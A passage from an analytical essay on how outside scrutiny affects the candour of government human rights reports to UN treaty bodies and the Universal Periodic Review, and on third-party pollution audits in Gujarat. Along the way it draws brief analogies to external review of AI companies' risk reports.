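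This affects the scores because Creamer and Simmons gave a point for answering questions that the committee had sent in advance. A government that previously ignored the committee would score 0 for responsiveness, but under the new procedure it would score at least 1 just by answering. If the committee asked how many prisoners had complained of beatings, the government might also gain a point for discussing practice and another for supplying data, and it would not have to admit a fault to earn any of these points.

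But simplified reporting came too late to explain the rise before 2007, and it did not reach all the committees at once. The United Nations (2010) noted that the Human Rights Committee, which reviews reports on civil and political rights, had decided in 2003 to send questions first but had not done so. A researcher could use these differences in timing to estimate how much of the later rise came from the procedure. Comparing states that accepted it with states that didn't would be less reliable, since the more cooperative governments may have accepted first.

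First reports are better evidence that candour really improved. They receive no score for responsiveness, the new procedure applied only to later reports, and a government that drops out before its first report never enters the average. Yet the first torture reports that governments submitted in the decade or so before 2012 scored considerably higher than those from the committee's early years. The two groups covered different countries. Sweden submitted the first report in 1988, two days before the deadline, while other governments took many years. If punctual governments also tend to be candid, this difference should have raised the early scores rather than the later ones.

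Creamer and Simmons suggest that governments writing their first reports had learned from other countries' reports and dealings with the committee. That seems likely, but what they learned is less clear. They may have learned that they could admit faults without much harm, or they may have learned which admissions please a committee. A government that had learned either lesson could have written Passage B.

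They also suggest that the committee's writing improved. Its early concluding observations often expressed vague concern, while later ones made specific recommendations, which are easier to answer. This change could be an alternative explanation for why governments became more responsive, or it could be one way in which shadow reports made them so. Committee members draw on shadow reports, so outsiders may have helped to make the recommendations harder to evade.

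### Silence in new democracies

A government that sends no report receives no score, so the trend in scores cannot show whether scrutiny keeps governments from reporting. Creamer and Simmons therefore also examined which governments submitted the torture reports they owed.

Neither a country's torture record nor its level of democracy predicted whether it would report. Stable autocracies were about as likely to submit reports as stable democracies, but new democracies were less likely to. Governments submitted 64 per cent of the reports in the data. The estimates imply that a country that would otherwise have had that average chance of submitting had a chance of about 41 per cent if it was a new democracy. The chance fell to about 20 per cent within two years of a large move towards democracy, although this figure is based on few cases.

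The new democracies that did report were unusually frank. Creamer and Simmons compared each country's reports over time, allowing for the general rise in scores, and found that they tended to admit more after the country became a democracy. The result therefore does not merely reflect a few countries with a long tradition of openness.

The "new" democracies, however, include any country that counted as a democracy in the year of the report but had been below the threshold at some point since the Second World War or independence. Spain, a dictatorship until the 1970s, still counted as new in 2010. The result on frankness therefore applies to countries that were once undemocratic, many of which had been democratic for decades when they reported.

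Creamer and Simmons found that less democratic governments admitted less. They also found no relation between how much a country tortured and how much its government admitted. Governments that torture often have more to confess, so if all governments were equally candid, one would expect the worst offenders to admit the most. The missing relation is only weak evidence that they concealed more, because a government can also score well by being thorough about small faults. Autocracies may report in order to whitewash, but Creamer and Simmons only mention whitewashing as a possibility. They did not measure it, which would have required knowing the truth.

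This fits the idea that exposure can make a false report risky without making candour attractive. An autocrat can submit a flattering report with little fear that an opposition party or a newspaper at home will contradict it. A new democratic government faces both, and its opponents could use a self-critical report against it. Some governments in that position apparently prefer to send nothing, like the invented developer that chose silence once exposure became more likely. These governments had a legal duty to report, but the consequences of ignoring it were evidently too weak to make them comply.

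The silence has other possible explanations. A government in its first year may have more urgent work than a report to Geneva, as Creamer and Simmons acknowledge. Some of the apparent silence may also be delay, because they counted each report in the year the government submitted it and each missing report in the year it was due. If a new government sent its report three years late, that report did not raise the submission rate for the year of the transition.

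The frankness may also be less impressive than it looks, because a new government can use its first report to describe the abuses of the regime it replaced, which does it little harm and may win it support. Creamer and Simmons expected this motive to matter, but their scores do not separate a government's admissions about its own conduct from accusations against its predecessor. AI developers would rarely have this motive, since they rarely have a predecessor to blame.

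Legal risk may also make governments less candid. States that allow individuals to bring complaints of torture to the committee were more likely to submit reports. Their reports scored 1.3 points higher on average, but the difference disappeared when Creamer and Simmons accounted for other influences. They suggest that some of these governments may have feared that complainants would use an admission against them. A developer facing lawsuits has the same reason to be cautious about admissions.

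Governments were more likely to report when others in their region did. A country with an average chance of reporting, 64 per cent, would have had a 76 per cent chance if the share of due reports submitted in its region had been ten percentage points higher. Creamer and Simmons think that governments copy their neighbours and take widespread silence as permission. Neighbours also share political histories and regional institutions, which could explain part of the pattern. Still, the finding suggests that governments face the fewest consequences for not reporting where few others report, and that outsiders may get more reports by working on a group of neighbours than on one country at a time.

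### Watchdogs as a partial test

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shadow reports on candour, because Creamer and Simmons had no comparison group of governments that wrote without the prospect of a shadow report. Comparing democracies with other governments is a poor substitute, since democracy also brings elections, courts and a freer press.

The nearest thing to a counter-reporter in the 2015 analysis is a country's official human rights watchdog. The United Nations human rights office encourages these watchdogs to send their own shadow reports. Countries with a watchdog scored about 1.1 points higher out of six than countries without one. But the gap vanished when Creamer and Simmons compared each country with itself over time and allowed for other influences, so setting up a watchdog did not seem to lead a government to admit more.

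Countries with watchdogs did respond more fully to the committee's concerns, and this relation held in the stricter comparison, as one would expect if an official critic at home made the committee's criticism harder to ignore. However, the estimate is shaky because it comes from only 180 reports, and the method tends to exaggerate effects when each country contributes so few. Some of the other estimates in the analysis are implausibly large.

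A watchdog is also compromised as a counter-reporter, because the United Nations principles for these institutions make them responsible for contributing to the government's own report. It may therefore help write the document it later criticises. The better answers may come from the watchdog's expertise rather than from the government's fear of being contradicted. To find out, a researcher would have to compare governments whose watchdogs only helped draft the report with those whose watchdogs also sent their own report to Geneva.

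## The Universal Periodic Review: governments judging one another

In the Universal Periodic Review, which the United Nations Human Rights Council began in 2008, governments review one another, whereas treaty bodies consist of experts. Each of the 193 UN member states is reviewed every four to five years, and any other member state may comment on its record and recommend changes.

The review also covers more countries and subjects than the Committee against Torture, which can examine only the states that joined its treaty, and only on the matters in that treaty. Shah and Sivakumaran's *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review* lists the standards that governments apply to one another: the United Nations Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties the reviewed country has joined, its voluntary pledges, and any recommendations it accepted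 in earlier rounds. Governments therefore judge a country partly on what it promised at earlier reviews.

Reviewers receive three documents beforehand: the government's self-report, a compilation by the United Nations human rights office of what treaty bodies and other United Nations experts have found, and the office's summary of submissions from outside groups. Other governments question the delegation and make recommendations in a three-and-a-half-hour session. The government later either accepts each recommendation or "notes" it, which is in effect a refusal, and the Council adopts the outcome.

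Outside groups may attend the session but not speak at it, as Lane and Storey (2026) explain in *Achieving Universality*. The groups can comment only later, when the Council adopts the outcome. A treaty body member who reads a shadow report can put the report's questions to the government directly. But in the Universal Periodic Review, a group needs another government to raise its point, and that government must consider its own relations with the country under review.

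### From submission to recommendation

Suppose local groups in the invented country submit their testimony from forty former detainees, name the three police stations, and ask prosecutors to investigate those stations within a year. United Nations staff condense this and submissions from thirty other groups into a line stating that several organisations reported ill-treatment in custody and called for investigations. A neighbouring government, whose own review is due next year, recommends that the country "continue its efforts to improve conditions of detention", and the country accepts. Nobody has written anything false, but the names of the stations, the number of witnesses and the deadline are lost, so the government can claim success whatever its officers do.

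Real recommendations lose detail in the same way. In an example from McMahon's *The Universal Periodic Review* (2013), Amnesty International wanted Bahrain to allow demonstrations for election purposes. Japan recommended that Bahrain take the necessary measures to guarantee freedom of expression, association and peaceful assembly, which includes the demonstrations but is much harder to check. Human Rights Watch did better when it wanted Kazakhstan to cap defamation awards. The Netherlands recommended that Kazakhstan revise its libel law to limit them.

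McMahon measured how often outside groups' proposals reappear in governments' recommendations. The United Nations summaries for reviews between December 2008 and May 2012 contained 6,967 recommendations from outside groups, and he compared 2,448 of these with what governments went on to recommend. Governments made nearly the same recommendation in 27 per cent of cases and a more general one in another 40 per cent. The remaining 33 per cent did not reappear.

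McMahon does not claim that the groups caused the matches, and many of the general ones could be coincidence. He counted a general match whenever a government's recommendation dealt with the same issue and could reasonably be read to include the group's. By Schmidt's count, countries received about 150 recommendations per review in the first two cycles, and a list that long will cover most subjects even if no diplomat has read the summary. Comparing the submissions about Bahrain with the recommendations to a similar country would show how many matches arise by chance. The 27 per cent is better evidence of influence, though a diplomat and a campaigner can think of the same reform independently.

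The count also misses some influence. Groups lobby diplomats at embassies and in Geneva, and some of what they ask for never appears in the summary. When McMahon checked a few summaries against the original submissions, he found that United Nations staff had left out a modest number of recommendations.

Studies disagree on whether governments resist advice that originates with outside groups. McMahon reports that Lawrence Moss studied 16 states reviewed in 2008 and found that they accepted 38 per cent of the recommendations that matched outsiders' concerns and 57 per cent of the others. In McMahon's own data, governments accepted 80 per cent of matched recommendations and 74 per cent of all recommendations. But his figures for acceptance, rejection and unclear answers to matched recommendations add up to 106 per cent, because several governments sometimes made the same recommendation and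 received different answers. Scaling the figures to total 100 lowers acceptance to about 75 per cent, almost the same as the overall rate.

The subject of a recommendation made a bigger difference. Governments accepted 94 per cent of the matched recommendations on disability but only 66 per cent of those on freedom of expression. McMahon attributes this difference to free expression's challenge to state power.

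### Friends and rivals

Terman and Byun, in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), analysed the review's recommendations and found that states tend to confront adversaries on sensitive issues that undermine a government's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. For example, a rival might ask about political prisoners, while an ally might ask about services for disabled people.

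Yet Terman and Voeten (2018) found that governments accept recommendations from states with close strategic ties to them more often than substantially identical ones from other states. Together, the two studies suggest that the governments whose recommendations on torture are most likely to be accepted are among the least likely to make them.

Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, as UCLA describes it, treats politics as integral to successful shaming and warns that criticism from adversaries often backfires. That is a reasonable defence of political reviewing if the aim is to change conduct, but it doesn't help with accuracy, because the recommendations a country receives reflect its alliances as well as its record. Acceptance is also a weak measure of influence, since a government may accept a friend's recommendation because it expects the friend not to check.

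Counting criticisms is a poor way to detect this bias, because countries with many free and well-funded campaigners will attract more criticism even from impartial reviewers. McMahon found that outside groups directed their proposals disproportionately at Western and Eastern European states, probably for this reason. The Heritage Foundation's *Universal Periodic Review Reflects “Deficiencies” of Human Rights Council* (2021), a commentary from a conservative American think tank, calls the review vulnerable to politicisation and complains that the United States has received more criticism than other countries, but that difference could arise without bias.

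Recommendations also vary in how demanding they are. McMahon classified them on a five-level scale, based mainly on the first verb in each. The examples in the table are invented, and the shares are for all recommendations governments made in the sessions he studied.

| Level | What the recommendation asks for | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeking help or sharing information | Request foreign trainers for the police | 2% |
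| 2 | Continuing existing efforts | Continue to train the police | 14% |
| 3 | Considering a change | Consider opening a complaints office | 10% |
| 4 | General action | Strengthen police accountability | 39% |
| 5 | Specific action that others can verify | Open a complaints office | 35% |

McMahon's *The Universal Periodic Review: A Work in Progress*, a 2012 study of the first cycle, reports that more democratic states tend to make more action-oriented recommendations, in every region. A third of recommendations reached the top level, but a specific request can still be an easy one. International instruments such as treaties were the most common subject of governments' recommendations, at 20 per cent, but made up only 9 per cent of the outside groups' proposals. Ratifying a treaty is easy to verify, but Hathaway's work on ratification gives little reason to expect that the police will then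 behave differently.

Friendly governments can also leave critics less time by filling the session with praise. In November 2024, 88 states made 279 recommendations to Nicaragua. Even if Nicaragua had not spoken and the 88 had shared the whole session equally, each would have had less than two and a half minutes. Some governments choose between praise and criticism on political grounds. North Korea's choice, for example, depends mainly on how close it is politically to the country under review. If AI companies reviewed one another, a developer's investors and chip suppliers could fill the session with compliments on its published research, leaving a rival two minutes to ask about a failed safety test.

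### Groups that speak for the government

Governments also create or fund some of the supposedly independent organisations that write about them. McMahon reports that these groups have sometimes inflated the number of soft recommendations and of favourable responses to them. Anecdotal evidence suggests that the groups may have been active in the reviews of China, Venezuela and Cuba, but no credible database identifies them, and people disagree about which groups count.

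McMahon thinks the distortion is limited across the 27,000 recommendations made by 2013. Many countries have no such groups, and a group that wants a soft recommendation still has to persuade another government to make it. That is probably right on average, but the damage would be concentrated in countries where real critics fear retaliation and write less. A few favourable submissions could make up much of the summary there, and a diplomat cannot tell from an organisation's name who pays for it. The equivalent among AI companies would be a favourable submission from a research institute that the developer under review secretly funds.

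This problem affects any count of counter-reports, including the counts of shadow reports on torture, because ten submissions may contain less independent information than two.

### Accepting without acting

*Beyond Promises* (2014), a report by UPR Info, an organisation that tracks the review, examined what governments had done about recommendations by the midpoint between two reviews. They had taken some action on 55 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of those they had only noted. Governments may accept recommendations they already plan to carry out, so the gap does not show that accepting a recommendation makes a government act on it.

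Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking, who edited a book on the review, use "ritualism" to describe governments following the procedure but losing sight of its purpose. A ritualist government sends a large delegation, thanks every speaker, accepts most of the recommendations and changes little. It may even admit problems candidly, because doing so is part of the performance. An AI company could likewise accept a recommendation to strengthen its testing, then run the same tests on its next model before releasing it.

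Ritualism is difficult to measure, because a government that acts around the time of its review might have acted anyway. But the Council drew lots in September 2007, with some constraints, to decide the order of reviews, so whether a country faces review in a given year has little to do with how its government is behaving. This allowed Schmidt to compare years with and without a review from 2008 to 2020.

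Governments released or pardoned political opponents in 4.4 per cent of review years and 2.4 per cent of other years. If a government had not put its own officials on trial for abuses the year before, the chance that it would begin to do so rose from 13.5 to 18.2 per cent in a review year. Schmidt found no sign of either change in the years before or after a review, and no effect on torture, political killings or abuse overall.

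Governments created only one truth commission, a body that investigates past abuses, in a review year, when the usual rate would have produced about seven. They created 28 in years without a review. Schmidt attributes this to governments under scrutiny avoiding the creation of new evidence against themselves. If he is right, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants honest self-reports, because a government that never investigates can truthfully report that it knows of no abuses. An AI developer that expected hostile reviewers might run fewer tests for the same reason.

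But the evidence on truth commissions is thin. The estimates for both commissions and trials are sensitive to a stricter check that holds fixed the review dates of 56 states whose dates were determined by their Council membership. With only one commission in a review year, it is also hard to tell whether governments cancelled their plans or postponed them.

Schmidt's best example is Israel, which announced at its review in October 2013 that it would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. The timing suggests Israel wanted credit from the reviewers. But it had agreed to the releases as a confidence-building measure with the Palestinians, so the review may have affected the announcement more than the decision.

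The lack of any effect on abuse is consistent with Creamer and Simmons's finding that a single review made little difference to torture. They estimated a larger effect for repeated reviews, but Schmidt's comparison cannot test that estimate because nearly all countries have gone through the Universal Periodic Review the same number of times.

### Near-universal participation and the American absence

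The best argument for the review is that governments take part. The Committee against Torture had received about 62 per cent of the reports due to it by 2012, whereas the United Nations human rights office still claimed 100 per cent participation in the Universal Periodic Review in July 2026. Governments may take part partly because the review treats them gently. *More Honey Than Vinegar* (2016) defends peer review on roughly these grounds, as a middle way between universal rights and national sovereignty that relies on ordinary diplomacy. UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) goes further and calls the review an efficient tool for improving human rights on the ground, but UPR Info also runs meetings where campaigners brief diplomats before reviews, so it has an interest in defending the review.

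Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the review's purpose. In *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, Carraro (2019) compared how capable the Universal Periodic Review and the treaty bodies are perceived to be of putting pressure on governments, helping them learn, giving an accurate overview of their performance, and recommending feasible steps. Perceptions are a fair guide to pressure, which works through what officials feel, but a poor guide to accuracy, because a diplomat can find an overview convincing without knowing what happens in police stations. Peer review has an obvious advantage in applying pressure, since a government has more to lose from offending its allies than from disappointing a committee. It has no such advantage in accuracy, where its condensed summaries and selective criticism count against it.

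Lane and Storey show that the claim of full participation was already overstated. Myanmar's third review remains unfinished because the United Nations has not settled who represents the country after the 2021 coup. Nicaragua took part in its 2024 session by recorded video, then announced that it was leaving the Council and never stated which recommendations it accepted. They argue that a figure that counts such cases as participation measures something closer to enrolment.

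The United States went further, announcing in August 2025 that it would not take part in its review that November and sending neither a report nor a delegation. The Council called on it to cooperate and rescheduled the review for a year later. The United States did not attend on 10 November 2026 either, becoming the first member to boycott the process fully, according to Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026). Washington accuses the Council of bias against the United States and Israel, CBS News (2026) reported that day.

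One absence among 193 states hardly changes the participation rate, but it tests what keeps the rate high. Israel missed its review in January 2013 and attended nine months later, after a long diplomatic effort. The same approach has so far failed with the United States, and the Council's rules offer little else beyond a provision that it will address persistent non-cooperation "as appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls on other governments to ensure consequences. Xinhua reports that the Council postponed the review until January 2027, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026) reports that the Council delayed deciding how to respond.

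Lane and Storey fear that other dissatisfied governments will also stay away if doing so has no consequences. Their fear is plausible, because Creamer and Simmons found that governments were less likely to report on torture when their neighbours did not report. However, no other state has yet copied the full boycott.

In 2025, American campaigners held an alternative "Peoples' UPR" in New York without their government. They could publish their evidence, but they had no self-report to contradict and no delegation to answer them.

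## Late reports, lost meetings and reprisals in the treaty bodies

Almost every government attends the Universal Periodic Review, but many never face the experts of the treaty bodies because they do not send a report. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 states that had joined the Convention against Torture had never filed a first report and 37 more had a later one overdue, which together made up 38 per cent of the members. A committee that does receive a report still needs meeting time to examine it and outsiders willing to contradict it, and both have become scarcer since 2017.

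### Governments that report late or never

By the end of 2023, 143 of 197 states owed a total of 483 reports under the human rights treaties, 208 of them first reports, according to the United Nations' *人权条约机构体系的现状* (2024), the Secretary-General's report on the state of the treaty bodies. The committees' chairs complained in 2023 that some reports were more than 25 years late, as ISHR noted at the time. The average state has joined about seven treaties and needs to miss only one deadline to count as overdue, so the 73 per cent of states with something overdue does not mean that reporting has collapsed since 2017.

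The totals had improved from two years earlier, when 169 states owed 591 reports. In 2022 and 2023 United Nations staff trained and supported officials in more than 100 countries, and governments sent in 223 overdue reports. Training probably helps most in small foreign ministries where nobody knows how to write a report. But part of the improvement may only reflect delays in the committees' reviews. A committee normally sets a government's next deadline when it finishes reviewing the last report, so no new report falls due while the last one is waiting.

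Committees can also review a country without a report. They warn the government first, and if nothing arrives they rely on shadow reports, other United Nations documents and whatever a delegation tells them. This removes much of the advantage of not reporting, but the number of overdue first reports fell only from 226 to 208 in the two years to the end of 2023. These reviews also take up scarce meeting time, and there is still no self-report that shadow reports could make more honest.

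The disability committee has tried an incentive instead. In March 2026 it piloted a fast track for the least developed countries and small island states, according to a speaker at the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. Once such a government submits its first report, the committee goes straight to scheduling a meeting with its delegation. That could appeal to governments that want advice, but it will do little to persuade those that want to avoid questions.

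### The arithmetic of waiting

At the end of 2023, 373 reports were waiting for review, and the committees had been reviewing about 136 a year. The United Nations estimates that clearing the backlog would take 2.74 years, which is the first number divided by the second. That is roughly how long a report at the back of the queue would wait. But governments submitted an average of about 116 new reports a year between 2020 and 2023. At that rate, the queue would shrink by only about 20 reports a year and take about 18 years to disappear.

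The table applies the same division to two other situations. The second row adds the 483 overdue reports to the queue, and the third uses public data on the cuts compiled in ISHR's *UN financial crisis*.

| Situation | Reports waiting | Reviews a year | Years to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 373 | 136 | 2.7 |
| End of 2023, if every overdue report had arrived | 856 | 136 | 6.3 |
| January 2026, at the pace of 2025 | 332 | 103 | 3.2 |

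The committees evidently rely on governments to be late. If every government had caught up at once, the wait would have more than doubled.

Between 2023 and 2026 the queue of reports shrank, but the wait for a review grew longer. The committees carried out about 145 reviews in 2024 and 103 in 2025. For the queue to have fallen to 332, governments must have filed only about 104 reports a year, fewer than before. They may have stopped hurrying, since an official has little reason to finish a report this year if no committee will read it for another three years.

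The wait has since grown again. Clearing the backlog would now take almost four years, and the gap between two reviews of the same country could reach 14 years, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). ISHR compares this backlog with one of two years in 2023, which somewhat overstates the deterioration because the United Nations' own figure was 2.74 years. Some committees are slower than average. By autumn 2025 the disability committee had 54 reports waiting and a delay of nearly five years, and more than 30 of its member states had never had a first review.

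Delay weakens the counter-report as well as the self-report. Suppose the groups in the invented country collect testimony from forty former detainees in 2023, but the committee doesn't meet the government until 2027. The delegation can reply that the officers concerned have left and that the police have new rules. The groups would have to find new witnesses and pay for a second investigation to answer that. An external review of an AI developer's risk report would be out of date much sooner, since Anthropic replaces its reports every three to six months.

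### How the committees lost their meetings

In April 2014 the General Assembly adopted a formula for the committees' resources. It bases meeting time for state reviews on the average number of reports that governments submitted in the previous four years, and meeting time for individual complaints on figures from the previous two years. It adds 5 per cent for the backlog and two weeks per committee for other work.

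The formula awkwardly entitles the committees to less meeting time when governments submit fewer reports. Their entitlement was 95.9 weeks a year from 2024, and it falls to 90.75 for 2026 and 2027. The 5 per cent is also far too small. On an intake of 116 reports, it allows about six extra reviews a year, so committees that kept strictly to the formula would need more than sixty years to clear the backlog of 373 reports.

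Governments did not fully fund even this. They approved enough staff to match the meetings when the formula began, but staffing did not keep up as the entitlement to meetings grew. Amnesty International's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission with other campaign groups, dates the shortfall from 2017 and blames governments for rejecting budget requests and the Secretary-General for sometimes asking for too little.

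In May 2019 the chairs of all ten committees protested that the United Nations might cancel sessions that year for lack of money, as reported in Scoop's *UN budget shortfalls seriously undermine work*. The Committee against Torture first lost a session to a cash shortage six years later, in 2025.

The next crisis was worse because the United Nations restricted hiring from July 2023. The General Assembly approved new posts for the committees in the 2024 budget, but the Secretariat could not fill any of them for at least the first part of that year. The committees on children's rights and women's rights also lost preparatory meetings in 2024. According to ISHR, the children's committee then had 69 reports waiting, which its chair estimated was about three years' work.

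In 2025 the committees lost 28 weeks of meetings. ISHR puts this at 30 per cent of their time, while 185 organisations put it at 40 per cent in a statement summarised in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026). The lower figure fits the 95.9 weeks better. Cancelling one session of the Committee against Torture postponed six country reviews and the consideration of 30 individual complaints.

In 2026 the United Nations cancelled about 40 per cent of scheduled meeting time, which postponed 51 more reviews. The Human Rights Committee lost a whole session for the second year running. Governments had also cut 18 (16 per cent) of the posts that support the committees.

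The children's committee, for example, was due to review nine countries in September 2025. The United Nations cancelled the session, and the committee tentatively moved all nine reviews to January 2026, with a new deadline of 15 December for additional information, according to Child Rights Connect's *100th session is cancelled*. But the January session lasted three weeks instead of four, and its programme listed only seven of the countries, so Burkina Faso and Uganda had to wait again.

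Some committees worked around the cuts. When the committee on racial discrimination lost its August 2025 session, members met online to discuss a draft recommendation on reparations, with volunteer interpreters. Online meetings work for drafting, but they do not replace a public session in which a delegation has to answer questions.

According to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026), the General Assembly amended a longstanding rule on 30 June 2026 to ease the cash crisis, but severe funding problems remain. In November governments prepared a resolution on the treaty bodies that repeated their commitments from two years earlier and added no new measures.

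A government that pays its dues late for purely domestic reasons still helps to postpone its own review. But the committees examine the same governments that set the budget, and campaigners believe that some of them resist spending on treaty bodies in particular. A reviewer of AI companies that depended on their contributions would be just as exposed, even if no company ever threatened to withdraw its money.

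### Two reforms that ran out of money

The eight-year calendar was meant to end both late reporting and the backlog of reviews. Review dates would be fixed well in advance, so governments could no longer postpone a review by failing to report, and local groups could plan their research and travel. In 2024 the committees' chairs asked the General Assembly to approve the calendar.

The calendar has not come into force, mainly because it costs more than governments will pay. During its first eight years, nine committees would need 117.7 weeks of meetings a year, about 30 per cent more than the 90.75 weeks the 2014 formula provides. If the United Nations scheduled all 90.75 weeks in 2026 and cancelled 40 per cent of them, it held about 54 weeks, less than half of what the calendar requires.

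Simplified reporting made more progress. By 2024 seven of the eight committees that review periodic reports offered it, and four applied it unless a government opted out. The chairs wanted to extend this to every committee once resources allowed. But by February 2026 some committees had begun to abandon it, reportedly because they could not afford it.

The reason is probably that simplified reporting, which was meant to make reporting easier, moves work from the government to the committee. Staff have to research a country before they can draft its list of questions, and the government can't answer until it receives them. The Human Rights Committee adopted fewer of these lists in 2025. Without enough staff, the procedure gives governments another reason to report late.

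### Members who depend on governments

Governments nominate and elect the committee members, who serve in a personal capacity and receive no salary. Many work for a government as diplomats, civil servants or advisers, partly because few people can do unpaid work in Geneva for weeks every year unless an employer lets them. A member who wants a second term also needs votes from governments that the committee may soon question.

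The main remedy is the Addis Ababa Guidelines, which the committees' chairs endorsed in 2012. They bar members from taking part in reviews of their own country. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but not with a member's reluctance to embarrass an ally or a state that votes in committee elections. GATE's *Upholding human rights and participation* (2026), a joint submission by civil society organisations, still asks members to disclose conflicts of interest promptly, including links to governments and regional groups. It also calls for an open online platform for assessing candidates before elections, when outsiders can still object.

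It is hard to tell how much this dependence softens the reviews. Some governments complain of the opposite. New Zealand's officials, for example, accused a committee of trusting campaigners too much. Committee members probably have more freedom than the diplomats who conduct the Universal Periodic Review on their governments' instructions. They also have one advantage over the reviewers of AI risk reports. Governments choose them collectively, so no single government can pick its own reviewers, whereas Anthropic picks its reviewer, subject to the approval of its Trust.

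### Punishing the people who give evidence

A committee that cannot investigate on site depends on people who can, and governments sometimes punish those people for helping. The Secretary-General publishes an annual report on reprisals against those who cooperate with the United Nations.

In July 2016 the Committee against Torture examined Burundi, where the authorities were violently suppressing opposition. Four Burundian lawyers had contributed to a shadow report. The government's delegation did not return for the second day of the review, and a prosecutor asked the bar association to disbar the four lawyers. The committee wrote to the government asking for assurances that nobody would suffer for cooperating. In January 2017 a court disbarred three of the lawyers and suspended the fourth.

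The annual reports cannot show how common this is. They leave out victims who never complain and those who would be in more danger if the United Nations published their case. A low count may therefore mean that a government does not retaliate, or that its critics have stopped writing to the United Nations. Self-censorship is also hard to measure, because a group that decides not to file a shadow report usually leaves no trace. The best evidence is indirect. Creamer and Simmons found that local groups, unlike international ones, were much more reluctant to report on governments that torture systematically.

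The number of groups that privately briefed the Committee against Torture fell from 111 in 2023 to 65 in 2025, but much of that fall has causes other than fear of reprisals. The committee held two sessions in 2025 instead of its usual three, which by itself would have cut the number to about 74. The United Nations had also ended video briefings for outside groups in January 2024.

Participation in the Human Rights Committee's sessions fell more steeply, from 220 people in 2024 to 94 in 2025. Losing one session in three would explain a fall only to about 147, and video briefings had already stopped by 2024, so something else must also have kept people away. Amnesty International and its co-signatories describe fear of reprisals as acute in many countries, but they also mention lack of money and sessions confirmed too late for people to arrange travel. According to GATE, some campaigners receive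 their Swiss visas only after the session has ended. The participation figures don't show how many people stayed away out of fear and how many were unable to travel.

In 2015 the committees' chairs endorsed the San José Guidelines on reprisals, which call for each committee to have a contact point for people under threat. The Committee against Torture appointed one of its vice-chairs, Peter Vedel Kessing, to this role at its spring 2026 session (UN Geneva, *Le Comité contre la torture achève les travaux de sa 84e session*, 2026). A contact point can raise a case with the government and publish the correspondence. That may deter a government that cares about its reputation, but the committee's letter did not save the Burundian lawyers' careers. Eleven years after the guidelines, campaigners are still asking the committees to assess risks and handle threats consistently.

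Confidentiality protects witnesses better, and committees can hear groups in private. An AI company cannot disbar its critics, but it can burden them with legal demands. Its employees may have even more reason to ask a reviewer to withhold their names. But anonymous evidence is easier to dismiss. If the groups in the invented country withhold the names of the forty detainees, the committee can still ask about the three police stations, but the government can reply that it cannot investigate.

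## Pollution reports in India and China: studies that measured the truth

A government's account of its police cells is hard to check, because a committee in Geneva cannot go back and count the beatings. Factory smoke is easier to check, because a second person can sample the same chimney a week later and compare the readings. Economists have used such comparisons to find out how often pollution figures in India and China were false, and what made them more accurate.

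### Plants that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant in the study described here had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, sample the waste water and chimney smoke, and send a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the rules, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

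The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) put the cost of a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, at about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. The board thought the audits too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the board was ignoring them.

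These audits were more like an external review that an AI developer commissions than a self-report, because the plant did not write them. The Gujarat experiment is therefore mainly about who should choose and pay the reviewer, and only indirectly about whether outside criticism makes a company's own reports more honest.

### Four changes to the audits

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to study all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

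Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same places on unannounced visits, usually about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

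Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants did not know that the colleges might take their own measurements. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants together.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
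| Within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors' reports were especially inaccurate for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did.

The auditors' false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' particle readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. The colleges' measurements ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were saving money by running their filters just hard enough to pass. Some clustering persisted under the new system, with 39 per cent of the auditors' readings in that range, compared with 14 per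 cent of the colleges'.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new system. The same firms were more truthful when the plant did not choose or pay them and someone might check their work, so honest firms had not simply replaced dishonest ones.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, the amount of oxygen that waste water uses up, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. But some plants were so far above the limits that they could cut their pollution a lot and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits rose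 by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

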